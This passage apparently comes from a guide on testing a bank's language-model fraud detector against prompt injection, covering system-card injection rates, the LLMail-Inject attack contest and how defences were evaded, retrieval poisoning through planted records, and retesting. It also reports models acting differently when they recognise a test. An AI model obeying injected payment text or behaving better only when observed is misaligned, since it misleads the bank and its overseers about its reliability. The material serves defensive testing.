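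The results apply to payment text only indirectly, because every attack arrived as a user's request rather than through a payment's reference text or a retrieved record. An agent is supposed to carry out its user's requests, so these attacks may be harder to refuse than a command in a memo field. The results by type of business, which include a separate rate for payments, are also hard to use because the paper's list of scenarios places a review of international transfers under securities and a review of insurance claims under credit.

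### Results for newer models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results show improvement, but they measure different things. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of attacks when the malicious instructions were in material the model received through a tool. That rate is roughly 75 times as high, but the two tests used different attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A bank choosing a model to read payment notes needs the second figure.

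Attack success also depends on the model's settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them. With the safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. By the earlier arithmetic, that result is still consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of similar environments. A bank that runs the model through its own software may not get the same safeguards, in which case the 31.5% figure is more relevant.

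In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. But when Anthropic tested the models as agents without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so progress against injection doesn't guarantee progress on related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same warning applies to fraud tests.

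Newer models also complicate testing because they can often tell a test from real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audits, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audits did not concern fraud, but a fraud detector that becomes more careful when it notices a test would look safer than it is. Testers should therefore build their cases from real payments, with believable names, amounts and histories, and mix them with ordinary payments.

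### Fixed test sets and testers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun and makes two versions of a system easy to compare, but developers can end up defending against those particular attacks. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, measured how much this matters by running a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Participants knew which defences were in place and how they worked, and could keep revising their emails. To succeed, an email had to be retrieved by the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send a specified message. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases.

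Models that had done well on fixed tests did much worse on the emails from this contest. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, had failed on less than 5% of attacks in existing tests but failed on 32% of the contest's. GPT-5 had failed on at most 0.2% of attacks in earlier tests of agents but failed on about 23% here, even when set to reason at length.

The contest also shows why a high detection rate can mislead. The table gives results for three detection methods. TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity that suggest outside text has diverted it from its task, while the judge is a language model that looks for injected instructions. The second column covers GPT-4o-mini on the last of the contest's four levels, where the attacker had to get the assistant to send out a figure from another email. The third column averages over all four levels.

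| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks detected, phase 1 | Attacks detected, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The judge detected 99.4% of the first-phase emails that had made the assistant send a message, yet almost a third of the teams that tried the fourth level got past it. With every defence active, 17% of teams succeeded. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions worked from start to finish, so the success rate per attempt makes the system look much safer than the share of successful teams does. The number of attempts also varied widely around the averages in the third column, from a few for some teams to thousands for others.

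Emails that evaded detection were less effective in the first phase, making the assistant call its sending tool 4% of the time, compared with about 19% for detected emails. Wording subtle enough to pass a filter may be too subtle to influence the model. This supports using several different defences, because text that gets past one may fail against another.

For the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues used what they had learned to strengthen the defences and invited new attacks. Nobody got past all the defences together on GPT-4o-mini. They had changed many things at once and dropped the two levels that required the attacker's email to win a place in the search results, so the contest doesn't show which change helped. The old text classifier detected a smaller share of the new attacks, which suggests that the attackers had also improved.

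A bank needs both kinds of test. It can run the matched cases after every change. Before launch, it can also give a few skilled testers a description of the defences and a fixed number of attempts to get past them. Some testers should learn only whether the payment went through, as a fraudster would, while others should get fuller feedback to show what a well-informed insider could do. The bank should record how many testers succeed and how many attempts they need. It can then add the successful attacks to the matched cases, but it should withhold some from anyone who trains or adjusts the system, so that later tests include attacks the system hasn't been adjusted to catch.

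Language models can help write further variations. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on techniques from the contest, without letting it learn from failures. The emails succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Automated attacks like these are an easy addition to human testing, but low success rates without any revision don't show how a detector would hold up against people who keep trying. A bank also can't rely on a simple simulator in place of its real model, since Pandey and Bhujang's simulator predicted a 92% success rate for an attack that never worked.

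### When to test again

A new model should trigger a full retest, even if it comes from the same developer and is better at everything else. Among the competition's 13 models, general ability had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance to attack. A newer model can be much more resistant than its predecessor. A set of previously successful attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. But improvement can be uneven. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection test, but that its scores on coding and computer-use safety fell between those of two earlier models. Changing how long the model reasons should also trigger a full retest. Kimi K2 resisted injection somewhat better with reasoning switched on, while Opus 4.8 with safeguards did slightly better with it off.

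The bank should retest the detector after changing its prompt, because instructions meant to help a model can make it perform worse. Koide and colleagues' more detailed phishing prompt cut GPT-5's failures by three quarters but made Grok 4 Fast fail more often. The bank should also rerun the legitimate cases, since a prompt that tells the model to be suspicious may simply produce more false alarms.

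Adding a data field gives outsiders another place to insert text, and changing the format can affect how easily the detector is manipulated even if the fields stay the same. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected more than 15,000 real injections from web pages and tested samples on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. The models followed up to 8% of the injections when the software had reduced the page to plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when it kept the page's structure. A bank that replaces a structured record with a plain-text paragraph could therefore weaken its detector without changing the model. The researchers found the injections by searching for familiar phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, so these rates apply to explicit commands and not to false claims.

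When the bank changes its retrieval rule, the planted-neighbour cases are the most important to rerun. An attacker needs a different number of planted records if the search retrieves 10 records instead of 20, if it measures similarity differently, or if the waiting period for undisputed payments is shorter. The bank should also rerun the other versions, because different records put different notes into the model's input.

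Some changes come from outside the bank. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, or fraudsters may find a method that no test included. The bank can guard against supplier updates by fixing the model's version where the supplier allows it and running the matched cases on a schedule. Small changes in the results will often be due to chance. If the results change for three frauds, chance alone would make all three go from caught to cleared one time in eight. With six frauds, it would do so one time in 64, and the bank should investigate before it lets the model close more cases.

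After launch, the bank can also add test payments to the live queue, provided the system moves no real money for them and keeps them out of the retrieval store. These tests check the whole process, including whether doubtful cases reach an analyst, and complement re-scoring real cases with and without their text. Whenever a later fraud report shows that a note or a retrieved record led the detector to clear a payment wrongly, the testers should turn that payment into a new matched case.
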